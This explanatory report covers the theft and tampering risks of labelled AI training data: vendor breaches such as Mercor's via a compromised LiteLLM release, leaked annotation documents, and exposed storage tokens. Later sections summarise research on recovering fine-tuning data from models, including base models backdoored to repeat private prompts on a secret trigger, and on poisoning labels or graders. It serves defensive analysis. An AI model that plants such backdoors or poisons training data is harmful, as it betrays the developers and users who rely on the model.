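# Security and misuse risks of labelled training datasets for AI models

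## What labelled training data is and why it is worth stealing or altering

Labelled training data consists of examples to which people have added an answer, a ranking, a grade or a category. AI developers first train a language model on a large amount of ordinary text, which gives it wide knowledge but no settled way of answering a request. They then train it further on a much smaller, chosen set of labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. The labels determine much of the finished model's behaviour, including which answers it favours, how it does office work and what it declines to do.

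Developers make some of this data themselves and buy more from data vendors, companies that recruit annotators (the people who write, rank or grade the examples) and sell the results. The datasets are small and expensive to make, and many people handle them before training begins, so someone who wants to copy one or insert something into it could try at several points.

### The main kinds

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether the landlord may keep the deposit because the carpet is worn. Annotators could turn that question into any of the products vendors sell.

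A demonstration pairs a prompt with an example answer for the AI to imitate. A housing lawyer, for example, writes the reply the developer wants, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce similar replies. Some annotators also write a reasoning trace, which gives each step that led them to the answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud.

A preference pair holds two responses to one prompt, with a label that marks the better one. For example, response A tells the tenant that the landlord may keep the money, while response B explains that ordinary wear does not usually count as damage and asks how long the tenancy lasted. The lawyer picks B. Developers often train a second model, the reward model, on many thousands of such choices so that it can score new responses. Those scores then guide the chatbot's training. The blogger ajing (2026) lists demonstrations and preference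 pairs first among the products of Mercor, a large vendor based in San Francisco.

A rubric is a checklist for grading. For the tenant's question, it might ask whether the answer separates wear from damage, whether it mentions the landlord's deadline for returning the money, and whether every law it cites exists. Rubrics spread because few kinds of work can be tested automatically. A computer can check whether a program runs, but not whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good, so developers began paying professionals to write out the standards. More than 30 of these workers spoke to The Verge and New York Magazine for a 2026 report, available in Chinese translation as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some write rubrics, some grade the rubrics, and others use them to judge chatbots' answers.

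A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a simulated task with a grader, which developers use to train models by trial and error. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI. They give the example of a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model has to build a table of revenue by region from raw figures, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. The tenant's case could become a simulated legal-aid office holding the lease, photographs of the carpet and an angry email thread, with the task of drafting a letter to the landlord. Vendors build environments on this scale by having teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants role-play a workplace and produce a hundred or more files about, for example, a fictional mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team then writes tasks set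 in that company that the model fails.

### Who can reach one preference pair

In this invented example, a developer wants its model to answer everyday legal questions better, so it orders 100,000 preference pairs from a vendor. One of the pairs contains the tenant's question. The table follows that pair from the order to the training run and lists the access each job normally requires, though a particular company may allow more or less.

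| Stage | What happens to the pair | Who can read it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The developer's staff define what makes one legal answer better than another | The developer's data team | The same team; one edit affects every later pair |
| Vendor | Managers turn the specification into instructions and hand out the work | Managers; everyone on the project sees the instructions | Managers |
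| Annotator | A lawyer compares A with B and records B | That lawyer | That lawyer, one pair at a time |
| Labelling software | A database saves the choice | Administrators, and the software's supplier if it hosts the data | The same people |
| Review | A second person accepts or corrects the choice | Reviewers, in batches | Reviewers |
| Storage | The vendor delivers the finished file and the developer keeps copies | Anyone with a login to either company's storage | Anyone whose login permits writing |
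| Training run | Engineers filter the pairs, mix them with other data and load them | Engineers, and outside computing services that handle the files | Engineers, and anyone who controls the loading code |

Vendors work hard to maintain secrecy among annotators. Projects run under code names, managers refer to the buyer only as "the client", and contracts forbid annotators to name the buyer, even to colleagues who have also worked it out. These rules protect the buyer's identity better than they protect the work. One annotator joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing prompts, ideal answers and the criteria for judging them, and any of them could have described the project's instructions to an outsider.

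The annotator's own computer is another weak point. Mercor has its workers install monitoring software, partly to stop them from using AI. One retail specialist told the reporters that the time allowed for each task had fallen from eight hours to three and a half. She switched the monitor off and pasted her prompts into Copilot and ChatGPT. Confidential material therefore went to two outside companies, and the vendor took in partly machine-written work that it would sell as human expertise, although nobody intended theft or sabotage.

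Labelling vendors sometimes improvise with ordinary office software. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, an annotator who worked on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026 describes typing rubrics into Airtable, a general-purpose online database, and waiting on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer. When vendors work this way, the security of labelled data also depends on the companies that supply the office software.

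More companies handle the data when it is used for training. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes the systems involved in one reinforcement learning run. Each simulated company arrived as a single archive file, which engineers uploaded to a cloud registry. A separate hosting company fetched a copy to start each attempt, and a language model reached over the internet judged the results. Between 300 and 550 attempts ran at the same time. A file of preference pairs needs less infrastructure, but the trend is towards environments, which pass through more systems.

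### What it costs to make and to copy

If each of the 100,000 pairs takes a lawyer 20 minutes, the job takes about 33,300 hours. At $90 an hour, that costs $3 million, or $30 a pair. The hourly rate is realistic. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile by an investment research firm, puts the average earnings of Mercor's experts above $85 an hour, and ajing gives a figure of about $95. Sacra reports that Mercor passes only 60 to 70% of its revenue on to contractors, so on those terms the buyer would pay between $4.3 million and $5 million.

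Copying the finished dataset costs almost nothing. With a thousand words for each prompt and its two responses, the whole dataset takes up roughly 600 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Because the owner still has the original, they may not notice that it was copied.

Altering the data is even easier, since someone can reverse the lawyer's choice by changing a single field from B to A. Checking that field properly takes another lawyer 20 minutes, so rechecking the whole dataset would cost as much as the dataset did.

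RL environments show the same imbalance at higher prices per item. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly priced a single task at $200 to $2,000, with rare ones reaching $20,000. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product as complex as Slack. In China, 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour in an app, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of office work.

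Vendors' revenues give a sense of how much of this material now exists.

- **Mercor.** Gross revenue, before payments to contractors, was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The company's chief executive put annualised revenue (a recent month multiplied out to a year) above $2 billion for June, as Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports. Sacra's estimate for the end of October is $3 billion.
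- **Handshake.** This company, which began as a job site for college graduates, has reached nearly $1 billion in annualised gross revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January, by The Information's account.
- **Surge AI.** Revenue for 2025 was $1.4 billion according to Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*. That outlet is little known, but the figure fits with SiliconANGLE (2025), which had the company above $1 billion a year by the middle of 2025.
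- **Ooak.** The newest of these figures concerns a Paris start-up that licenses corporate data and builds simulated offices. It passed $100 million in annualised revenue, as Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, reported on 1 December.

### The examples and the method behind them

A thief who copies the legal dataset gets examples that took $3 million of lawyers' time to produce. The instructions and rubrics that came with the order are valuable because they record what the developer means by a good answer and hint at where its model falls short. For example, an instruction to prefer answers that ask which country the tenant lives in before citing any law suggests that the model has been getting this wrong. Some buyers order rubrics only for problems that their model cannot yet solve, so a file of those rubrics amounts to a list of the model's current weaknesses.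 A rubric is also more reusable than a preference pair, because a competitor can apply it to any number of new answers, while the pair records a single comparison.

How much the method is worth is hard to say. ajing thinks it is arguably more valuable than a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but this is one blogger's judgement, unsupported by any case of a competitor profiting from a leaked rubric. Buyers' behaviour is better evidence. Barber and Denain found that developers were moving more of the work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. They also found that buyers pay four to five times as much for an exclusive environment. Part of that premium compensates the vendor for lost sales, but the buyer pays it to keep competitors from having the same material, and a leak immediately ends that exclusivity.

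This kind of secrecy is harder to keep when customers share a vendor. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that the company uses the same experts and evaluation methods in its work for AI laboratories and for other businesses, and presents this as an advantage. It may well be one, but it also means that knowledge gained on one customer's project can reach another's without anyone copying a file.

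Both kinds of value decline over time. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested that a developer might discard a task once its model passes it about 70% of the time, because further training on it would improve the model little. A stolen dataset is therefore worth most to someone whose model is somewhat behind the owner's.

### How far a small dataset can move a model

Mercor's guide of 1 September 2026 gives one example of how much labelled data can improve a model. Mercor used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,928 tasks written by experts in management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. It tested the model before and after training on APEX-Agents, a set of 480 separate tasks from the same three fields. Pass@1, the share of tasks that a model completes in full on a single attempt, rose from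 16.11% to 27.29%, or from about 77 tasks to 131. At Barber and Denain's usual prices, the training tasks would have cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million, less than the buyer's bill for the invented legal dataset.

The guide also compares the data with the other ingredients of training. On a smaller Qwen model, the best single change to the training algorithm added 3.9 points, while training as a whole moved each model's score by 10 to 12 points. Mercor published the training script, the finished weights and the test records, but not the 1,928 tasks, which are the part it sells.

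Mercor has a commercial interest in this result. It made the training tasks and the test and reported the score, and its *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks for licence. None of the training prompts or simulated companies appear in the test, but the two sets share a format, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with that format. The test also rewarded noncommittal answers until Mercor (2026) revised it a week after the guide came out, so the trained model could have gained points that way. However, the improvement largely held when the researchers had the model work through quite different software, and scores also rose on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Outsiders can rerun the tests on the published weights, but they cannot repeat the training without the tasks.

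Reporting the gain to two decimal places overstates how precisely it is known, but fewer than 2,000 examples probably did have a real effect. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) report that, in an earlier experiment, fewer than 1,000 of Mercor's examples nearly doubled another open model's score. Neither open model matched the best models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon now scores 82.4% on Mercor's leaderboard. But a dataset of this size is still worth having for a developer some way behind, and anyone who can alter it could affect a model just as much.

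### Secrecy, integrity and reuse

Loss of secrecy means that someone reads or copies data they have no right to. An intruder can break into a vendor, as happened at Mercor, or an annotator can tell outsiders what the data contains. Sacra counts the Mercor attack among the company's main risks. The legal dataset still trains the model as its owner intended, but the owner has lost a lead over competitors, and the people who did the work may have lost their privacy.

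Loss of integrity means that someone changes the data and the owner then trains on it. Deliberate changes are called poisoning. The attacker does not need to copy the data or see more than a handful of entries. An annotator can do it by reversing choices in their own batch. Attackers can also alter a grader, which affects every task that relies on it. Similar problems can also happen by accident. Mercor's engineers had a model that struggled to learn a whole class of tasks until they replaced a faulty tool for comparing files.

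In harmful reuse, someone lawfully buys a dataset or downloads a public release, then uses it to train something that the makers or the public would object to. A buyer of the legal dataset could reverse all 100,000 labels in its own copy and teach a model to prefer the answer that misleads the tenant. Mercor's *APEX–Agents*, the public release of the benchmark, includes a rubric and a model answer for each of its 480 tasks. Its terms forbid any use for training, but anyone who agrees to share their contact details can download the files. People may also object to who the buyer is, as with the sales by American vendors to Chinese developers described in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Passwords and encryption do little to prevent harmful reuse, because the owner has given the user access.

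## How labelled data leaks from vendors, tools and annotators

In March 2026 intruders broke into Mercor through a free software library the company had installed, which they had reached through a security scanner. It is the best-documented break-in at a data vendor so far, but nobody has shown publicly how much labelled data the intruders got. Other leaks needed far less skill. Some vendors left documents open to anyone with the link, some annotators passed on what they saw, and some engineers published the keys to their own storage. All these routes copy the data directly, which is easier than recovering it from a finished model.

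### How the intruders reached Mercor

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models. Users download it 97 million times a month, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Its developers release new versions through an automated pipeline, which tests the code, scans it for security flaws and publishes it on PyPI, the public index people use to install Python software. The pipeline's scanner was Trivy, another open-source tool, which a group known as TeamPCP had compromised.

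In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame the attack on three weaknesses in their pipeline. The pipeline did not specify a version of the Trivy scanner, so it used the malicious one. It ran every step in the same environment, and it kept the credentials for publishing releases there permanently, where the scanner could read them. They wrote this within days of the attack, while the investigation was still under way, and call it their present understanding.

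The attackers used those credentials to upload version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, according to FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the package to PyPI. The attackers did not change the source code on GitHub, so users who checked it there would have found nothing wrong. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

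Reports differ on the release date. The Next Web and one of the lawsuits it describes give 27 March. But LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives 24 March, FutureSearch independently recorded the same date, and Mercor says the intrusion it suffered began that day.

Forty minutes was long enough for the malicious version to reach companies because so much software is installed automatically. A company that had not pinned LiteLLM to a specific version could receive the malicious one during a routine rebuild, and other packages could install LiteLLM as a dependency without anyone choosing it. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image pins the versions of all its packages.

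The malware searched the machine for passwords, server login keys and cloud credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The first version ran when a program loaded the library, and the second ran whenever any Python program started. Users tried to warn each other on GitHub, but FutureSearch found that hundreds of bots had filled the discussion with spam and that it had been closed from the account of LiteLLM's owner.

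The malware only collected credentials, and the large theft at Mercor came afterwards. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter of 25 June to the experts affected, says the intruder was inside some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and confirms that they downloaded data. (The letter calls LiteLLM a code-scanning tool, but that describes Trivy.) Mercor does not explain how the intruder got from the stolen credentials to the data. Its fixes include regularly changing the keys to its cloud platforms, GitHub account and other online services, which suggests the intruder may have used such keys.

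Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly, but by its own dates the intruder had about six days, ending on the day the theft became public. Copying 4 terabytes in that time requires a speed of about 8 megabytes a second, which a good home internet connection can reach.

### What was stolen and what is only claimed

The hacking gang Lapsus$ announced on 30 March that it had Mercor's data. The Next Web reports that security researchers believe the gang was working with TeamPCP. The Record described the claimed haul as hundreds of gigabytes, while later accounts gave a figure of about 4 terabytes. Fortune (2026) could not confirm reports that the intruders had also reached datasets belonging to Mercor's customers. Mercor (2026) addressed some of these claims in a public statement on the same day as its letter to experts.

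| | Confirmed by Mercor | Claimed by the attackers, in court filings or in the press |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | An intruder downloaded data; no total given | About 4 terabytes |
| Contents | Personal information about some experts | 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly 3 terabytes of interview video and identity documents |
| People affected | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts; no employees | More than 40,000 people, with names and Social Security numbers possibly exposed |
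| Customers' material | "Very limited" impact | Datasets, labelling rules and details of secret projects |

Forty thousand people would be under 1% of Mercor's experts, so the two columns conflict less than they seem to. A lawyer for the plaintiffs and a company spokesperson could be referring to the same number of people.

The last row matters most for labelled data, but the evidence for it is thin. The source code, user database and interview material already add up to slightly more than 4 terabytes, and none of them is described as labelled data. Text takes up so little space that these sizes can't show how much labelled data there was. A hundred datasets the size of the invented legal order would total about 60 gigabytes, which could easily be lost in the rounding of "roughly 3 terabytes". The source code might also contain graders or task files for RL environments.

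Mercor attributes the limited impact to many customers running their projects on their own platforms. This is plausible, and customers can check it, because Mercor says it gave each of them the findings that concerned them. But the explanation doesn't cover every customer, and Mercor has good reason to describe the breach as small. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, wrote that the breach "may have exposed" customers' methods (how they select data, what they tell annotators to look for, and how they train), and that this might be the more serious loss. Personal data was stolen, and labelled data or instructions may have been stolen too, but the extent of that loss has not been measured.

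### The asking price

The stolen data was allegedly on sale for $1 million, and the offer was non-exclusive, so the sellers could sell it to more than one buyer. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* compares this price with what Mercor pays its contractors, which is more than $1.5 million a day.

The comparison is striking but deserves little weight. The $1 million was for all the stolen data, including personal records, and Kannegieter himself says it is unclear how much annotated data was in it. A gang with complete datasets from several leading developers might be expected to ask for more. But an established company would take a serious legal risk by buying stolen goods from a gang it could not trust, which would lower the price whatever the files contained.

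Kannegieter expects developers just behind the leaders, especially in China, to try to get hold of the data. He points out that American companies have accused several Chinese developers of training on their models' answers without permission. Those accusations are at most evidence of motive, and nobody has publicly identified a buyer or traced a model's abilities to the stolen files.

### How the customers responded and where things stand

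Within days, Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects running. Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April, when The Next Web published its account.

Meta later said it had ended the relationship altogether after a security review, as reported in Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This seems to conflict with Mercor's 25 June statement that all frontier labs had increased their work with the company over the previous few months, though perhaps Mercor no longer counted Meta among them. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers and reported that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach.

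Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April. HR Dive counted at least four class actions that month, all brought by people who had found work through the platform, and PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven by 23 April. One complaint, summarised in Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, concerns recorded interviews and facial biometric data, which contractors can't change as they would a stolen password. Some plaintiffs also allege that Mercor used interview recordings to train AI systems without properly telling people. If so, the stolen video would itself be training material. Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative.

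The company has done well commercially since the attack. According to Dina, it was still in talks with investors in July at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value before the attack. Riley has since reported that it raised $750 million at that valuation. Losing Meta must have hurt the company, but most of the lasting harm seems to have fallen on contractors, who were offered two years of credit monitoring.

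### Documents open to anyone with the link

Scale AI, another large labelling company, kept project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. In June 2025, reporters at Business Insider found 85 of these documents, totalling thousands of pages, about its work for customers including Meta, Google and xAI. Some were marked "confidential". They included Google's manuals for improving its chatbot, then called Bard, and a list of 700 prompts for an xAI project on conversation. Other files gave contractors' private email addresses and recorded which contractors Scale suspected of cheating.

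More is known about what leaked here than in the Mercor breach, because the reporters read the documents and found instructions and prompts in them. They found no sign that a competitor had used any of this material. Scale said that it was investigating and had stopped users from publicly sharing documents from the systems it managed.

Thousands of contractors join and leave a vendor's projects at short notice, and sending them all a document link that anyone can open is much quicker than setting up an account for each of them. But such a link works like a password that the whole workforce shares. The vendor cannot withdraw it from one person who has left, and may have no useful record of who has read the document.

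Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files, which put the data's integrity at risk as well as its secrecy. If the legal project's instructions had been in one of those files, a stranger could have deleted the line telling annotators to mark down answers that cite non-existent laws. Honest lawyers would then have passed those answers until someone noticed. There is no evidence that this happened at Scale, but it would have taken less effort than altering the finished dataset entry by entry, and the resulting labels would have looked like ordinary work.

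### Annotators who pass on what they see

Annotators have to see data to label it, so they can always photograph the screen. In the best-known case, which Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review in December 2022, pictures taken inside people's homes by Roomba robot vacuum cleaners reached social media. One showed a woman on the toilet. Guo obtained 15 of the images, which workers in Venezuela had posted in online groups where they discussed their jobs.

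The robots were iRobot test models from 2020. The company said they were used in the homes of employees and paid volunteers who had agreed to send in video, and that the machines carried a sticker warning of the recording. iRobot wanted its vacuum cleaners to recognise household objects, so it sent the pictures to Scale AI, whose workers drew boxes around the furniture and labelled it. iRobot said it had shared more than two million images with Scale. The fifteen leaked images were a tiny fraction of that, but this does not lessen the harm to the woman pictured. The workers broke their agreements by posting the images, but enforcing those agreements could not undo the leak.

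In February 2026, annotators at Sama, a Kenya-based company, told reporters about the private footage they had to watch from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, some of which showed people having sex. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the story came out, and Sama said this affected 1,108 workers, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

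These workers described what they saw, whereas the workers in the Roomba case posted the actual pictures. The public learned that strangers were watching video from people's glasses, which it had good reason to know. But confidentiality agreements cover both kinds of disclosure, and a developer worried about its secrets may treat both as leaks. A disclosure by an annotator is therefore not always a security failure, and workers' silence is not good evidence that a vendor is secure.

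Leaked text attracts less public attention than embarrassing photographs. An annotator who copies 50 prompts and a rubric into a private chat harms no one's privacy, and the buyer may never find out. Such leaks are therefore probably less likely to be reported, so the published cases are a poor guide to how common they are.

### Flawed labelling software, open storage and exposed tokens

Labelling software is usually a website with a database behind it, and it has the usual weaknesses of websites. Label Studio, a widely used open-source example, had a serious one until 2023. Every copy of the program used the same built-in secret key to confirm that a user had logged in. A second flaw let users read account details that should have been hidden. Someone who combined the two flaws could pose as another user, including an administrator, and read or change that person's labels. Security researchers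 found both flaws by testing the software, and the company behind Label Studio fixed them and published warnings. No theft of labelled data is known to have resulted. The fixes protect only those who install them, however, and a small team that runs its own copy can easily fall behind on updates.

A token is a string of characters that programs use in place of a password, and anyone who has it can access the account or files it covers. Engineers sometimes publish tokens by accident. Microsoft's AI researchers did so when they posted training data and image-recognition models on GitHub with a download link. They meant to share only a few folders, but the link contained a token that covered the entire storage account. Anyone who used the link could have reached 38 terabytes of files, including backups of two employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages. The security company Wiz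 discovered the mistake in June 2023 and described it that September.

The token also allowed its holder to change and delete files. An attacker could have replaced the published models or data with altered copies, which outside users would have downloaded from a genuine Microsoft address. The researchers had first exposed the storage in 2020, so an attacker had about three years to do this. Microsoft withdrew the token two days after Wiz reported it and said that no customer data had been exposed. Much of the 38 terabytes was unrelated to labelled data, but the leak began with an attempt to share training material, and a vendor delivering a private dataset through the same kind of link could make the same mistake.

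Training data can also leak within the company that collects it. In April 2026, Meta began recording detailed information about its employees' activity at work to improve its AI systems. By June that information had become visible across the company, and Meta paused the project, as TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) reports. The data consisted of recordings of Meta's own staff, not labelled examples bought from a vendor. Still, the incident suggests that developers who bring data collection in-house to protect their plans, as some now do, still have to control which employees can open which files.

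### Why one breach can hurt several rivals

Suppose a competitor of the developer in the legal example has ordered 50,000 graded financial reports from the same vendor. Both companies guard their own offices well, but the vendor keeps both orders in one storage account that a single administrator can open. An intruder with that administrator's password gets the legal pairs and the financial reports, along with both sets of instructions. Neither developer could have prevented the loss by spending more on its own security.

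The stolen files may be more valuable together than separately. With both sets of instructions, a third company could see which problems its two rivals consider urgent and where one of them has found a better way to grade. If the files become public, each victim can also read the other's. The vendor's customers may learn of the theft at different times or in different detail, because each depends on the vendor to tell it what was taken.

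If one customer pays to improve a vendor's security, that customer's competitors get much of the benefit, so each may prefer to let another pay. Leaving a vendor is also difficult because few companies can quickly supply thousands of lawyers, doctors and bankers. That may help to explain why OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it was still investigating. Customers can reduce the risk by keeping the work on their own platforms, although they still share the vendor's managers and annotators with other customers. If Mercor's account is right, this precaution limited the damage in March.

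Attacks further up the supply chain also affected many organisations at once. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. The earlier compromise of Trivy reached more than 1,000 business software environments, according to The Next Web, and led to a breach at the European Commission. Two developers that chose different data vendors could therefore still lose data on the same day if both vendors used the same library.

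A shared vendor can also become a problem without an intruder. In June 2025 Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, which was then working for several of Meta's competitors. OpenAI began to wind down its work with Scale (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). Sama, another vendor that had worked for both Meta and OpenAI, is closing and selling its assets, and it blames lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). When a vendor closes, its customers need their files returned or deleted while it still has employees who know where the copies are.

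## How training examples can be recovered from a trained model

A thief who cannot get into a vendor's storage may still be able to extract some of the training data from the finished model. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and the right prompt makes them reproduce those parts exactly or nearly exactly. Researchers have recovered large amounts of fine-tuning data this way, but mostly from models whose weights are public or whose base model the attacker had altered beforehand.

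### Why models memorise examples

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that each successive word of a training example becomes slightly more likely. Much of what the model learns this way is general, such as asking which country a tenant lives in before citing any law. But the model also learns the example's exact wording, and after enough adjustments it can complete the passage from its opening words.

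In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how recovery depends on the number of times an item is repeated in the training data. They put email addresses and phone numbers into a fine-tuning dataset between one and 50 times each, then prompted the trained models with the text that preceded each item. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, completed 16% of the items that appeared five times, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. Google's Gemma-3-1B completed almost none of the items that appeared ten times, but 62% of those that appeared 50 times. Each model was trained on the dataset three times over, so an item that appeared ten times in the dataset was used 30 times in training.

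Small datasets are at greater risk partly because each example makes up more of the training, and partly because developers can train on them several times. A model memorises much less from a single pass over a large dataset. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) trained a small research model on a million passages in one pass. The model could then reproduce 0.015% of passages from general web text, 4.1% from chatbot conversations and 4.6% from company emails. The conversations and emails contain a lot of duplicated and templated text. On the trend the paper measured, a model ten times the size memorises roughly 2.5 to 7 times as much.

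If the legal dataset consisted of demonstrations, the tenant's question would appear in it once, while the developer's standing instructions at the top of every prompt would appear 100,000 times. The model would therefore probably reproduce those instructions more readily than any one lawyer's answer.

### Regenerating the data from an open-weight model

Developers fine-tune chatbots on conversations in a fixed format, in which a special marker opens the user's turn. That format is usually absent from earlier training, so the model associates it with the fine-tuning data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used this association to recover that data. They gave OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is also public, only the opening of a conversation, with no question, and the model wrote both a question and an answer. The researchers generated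 a million of these texts and looked for the closest match to each among the 939,000 demonstrations in the fine-tuning dataset.

How much training data the researchers recovered depends heavily on what counts as a match. The usual method counts the edits needed to turn the model's output into the training example and requires a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the right answer and the original explanation, but changed some of the wrong options. That pair scored only 0.70. The researchers therefore used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. With this method, the same pair scored 0.986, above the 0.95 threshold they had chosen by reading examples at different scores. They estimated that text matching misses at least nine in ten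 of the recoverable examples.

The looser measure is suitable for judging commercial value, since a recovered question is just as useful to a competitor if its wrong options differ from the original's. It is weaker evidence of memorisation, because a model that has learned a type of question well can write a new one that happens to resemble an old one. Problems that appeared in several versions were easier to recover, as were examples that resembled text from earlier training.

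A more practical test is to train another model on the recovered data. Barbero and colleagues filtered the generated examples with Google's Gemini 2.5 and fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 of them. Compared with one fine-tuned on the original data, this model scored slightly higher on school-level maths (78% against 74%) but lower on harder maths (17% against 21%). The gap was largest on following precise instructions (50% against 66%), which is probably the skill that depends most on fine-tuning. The comparison omits the model's scores before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much either dataset contributed.

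The researchers also recovered, word for word, some of the questions used in the reinforcement learning of a model called Open-Reasoner-Zero. This surprised them because that kind of training rewards good answers and does not directly teach a model to repeat the questions. In another experiment, they extracted 57,000 problems from one model and used them to train another, which reached a similar level on four maths tests.

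### Base models altered in advance

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that the supplier of an open model can recover many of the prompts that others later use to fine-tune it. Before releasing the model, the supplier has to plant a backdoor that makes it repeat those prompts in response to a secret request. If a housing charity fine-tuned such a model on thousands of private questions from tenants and put the result online as a chatbot, the supplier could recover many of those questions by querying it.

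They tested four models on private datasets of 5,000 examples. In realistic conditions they recovered up to 76.3% of the prompts exactly, and 94.9% when they assumed the attacker already knew the first word of every prompt. In one comparison, they recovered 39.6% of the prompts from the altered model and 9.1% from an unaltered one. The altered models did as well as ordinary ones on general tests, so the charity would have had no obvious reason to be suspicious.

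The attack recovers prompts without their answers. The researchers argue that prompts are the more valuable part, because an attacker can have a strong model answer them again. This is true of maths problems but much less true of the legal dataset, where the buyer is mainly paying for the lawyers' judgement. The attack also took roughly 100,000 or more queries for 5,000 examples, which an operator who monitors traffic might notice.

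Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they tried was satisfactory. Testing a downloaded model with similar requests sometimes revealed the backdoor, but an attacker could avoid this by choosing a meaningless phrase as the secret request. More passes over the private data made the leak worse, and later safety training did not reliably stop it. However, one of their experiments suggests a simple defence. Some common training software teaches the model to predict the user's prompts as well as the answers. When they switched this off, the average overlap between the model's output and the real prompts fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, below the 13.4% they had measured for an unaltered model with the setting on. This does not protect the answers, which the attack did not target.

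An attacker can also tamper with the program code that comes with many downloaded models. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes such an attack aimed at rare strings, such as passwords and access keys, which earlier methods tended to miss. Once the victim's model is online, the attacker again needs only to query it.

### What each attacker needs

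| | Regenerating data from an open model | Altering the base model in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Anyone who downloads the finished model | The base model's supplier, or someone who tampers with the download |
| Access to the finished model | The weights, or control over the exact text the model receives | Ordinary queries |
| Action before fine-tuning | None | Alter the model and have the victim choose it |
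| What the attacker gets | Prompts and answers, many of them near copies | Prompts, many of them exact |

Developers who publish their weights are exposed to the first attack. The second mainly threatens smaller organisations that fine-tune someone else's model. A large developer that trains its own base models and keeps the weights private is not directly exposed to either.

Training data can leak from a model even when its weights are kept private. Some companies let customers fine-tune a copy of a closed model, which can weaken its restrictions. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT reproduced pieces of New York Times articles after such fine-tuning. The articles came from OpenAI's earlier training data, not from the customer's examples, so the experiment does not show that one customer can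 read another's dataset.

### Why recovered text is an unreliable copy

In both main experiments, the researchers could check their results against the original dataset. A real attacker would have many plausible questions and no certain way to tell which were genuine. Getting the same output repeatedly would not prove that it came from the dataset. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models memorise false answers they generated during reinforcement learning, become more likely to produce them than an admission of ignorance, and retain them as training continues. An attacker could therefore get the same false legal claim many times even though no annotator wrote it.

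A failed attempt to recover training data also proves little, because the result depends heavily on how the tester prompts the model. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that putting a passage into chat format substantially lowered the amount of ordinary training text that models reproduced. The same format helped Barbero and colleagues recover fine-tuning data, so a test that recovers little of one kind of data may not indicate how much of the other can be recovered. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) reports that task bots, which produce structured commands for booking systems and similar software, need different methods again.

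### Why preference labels are harder to recover

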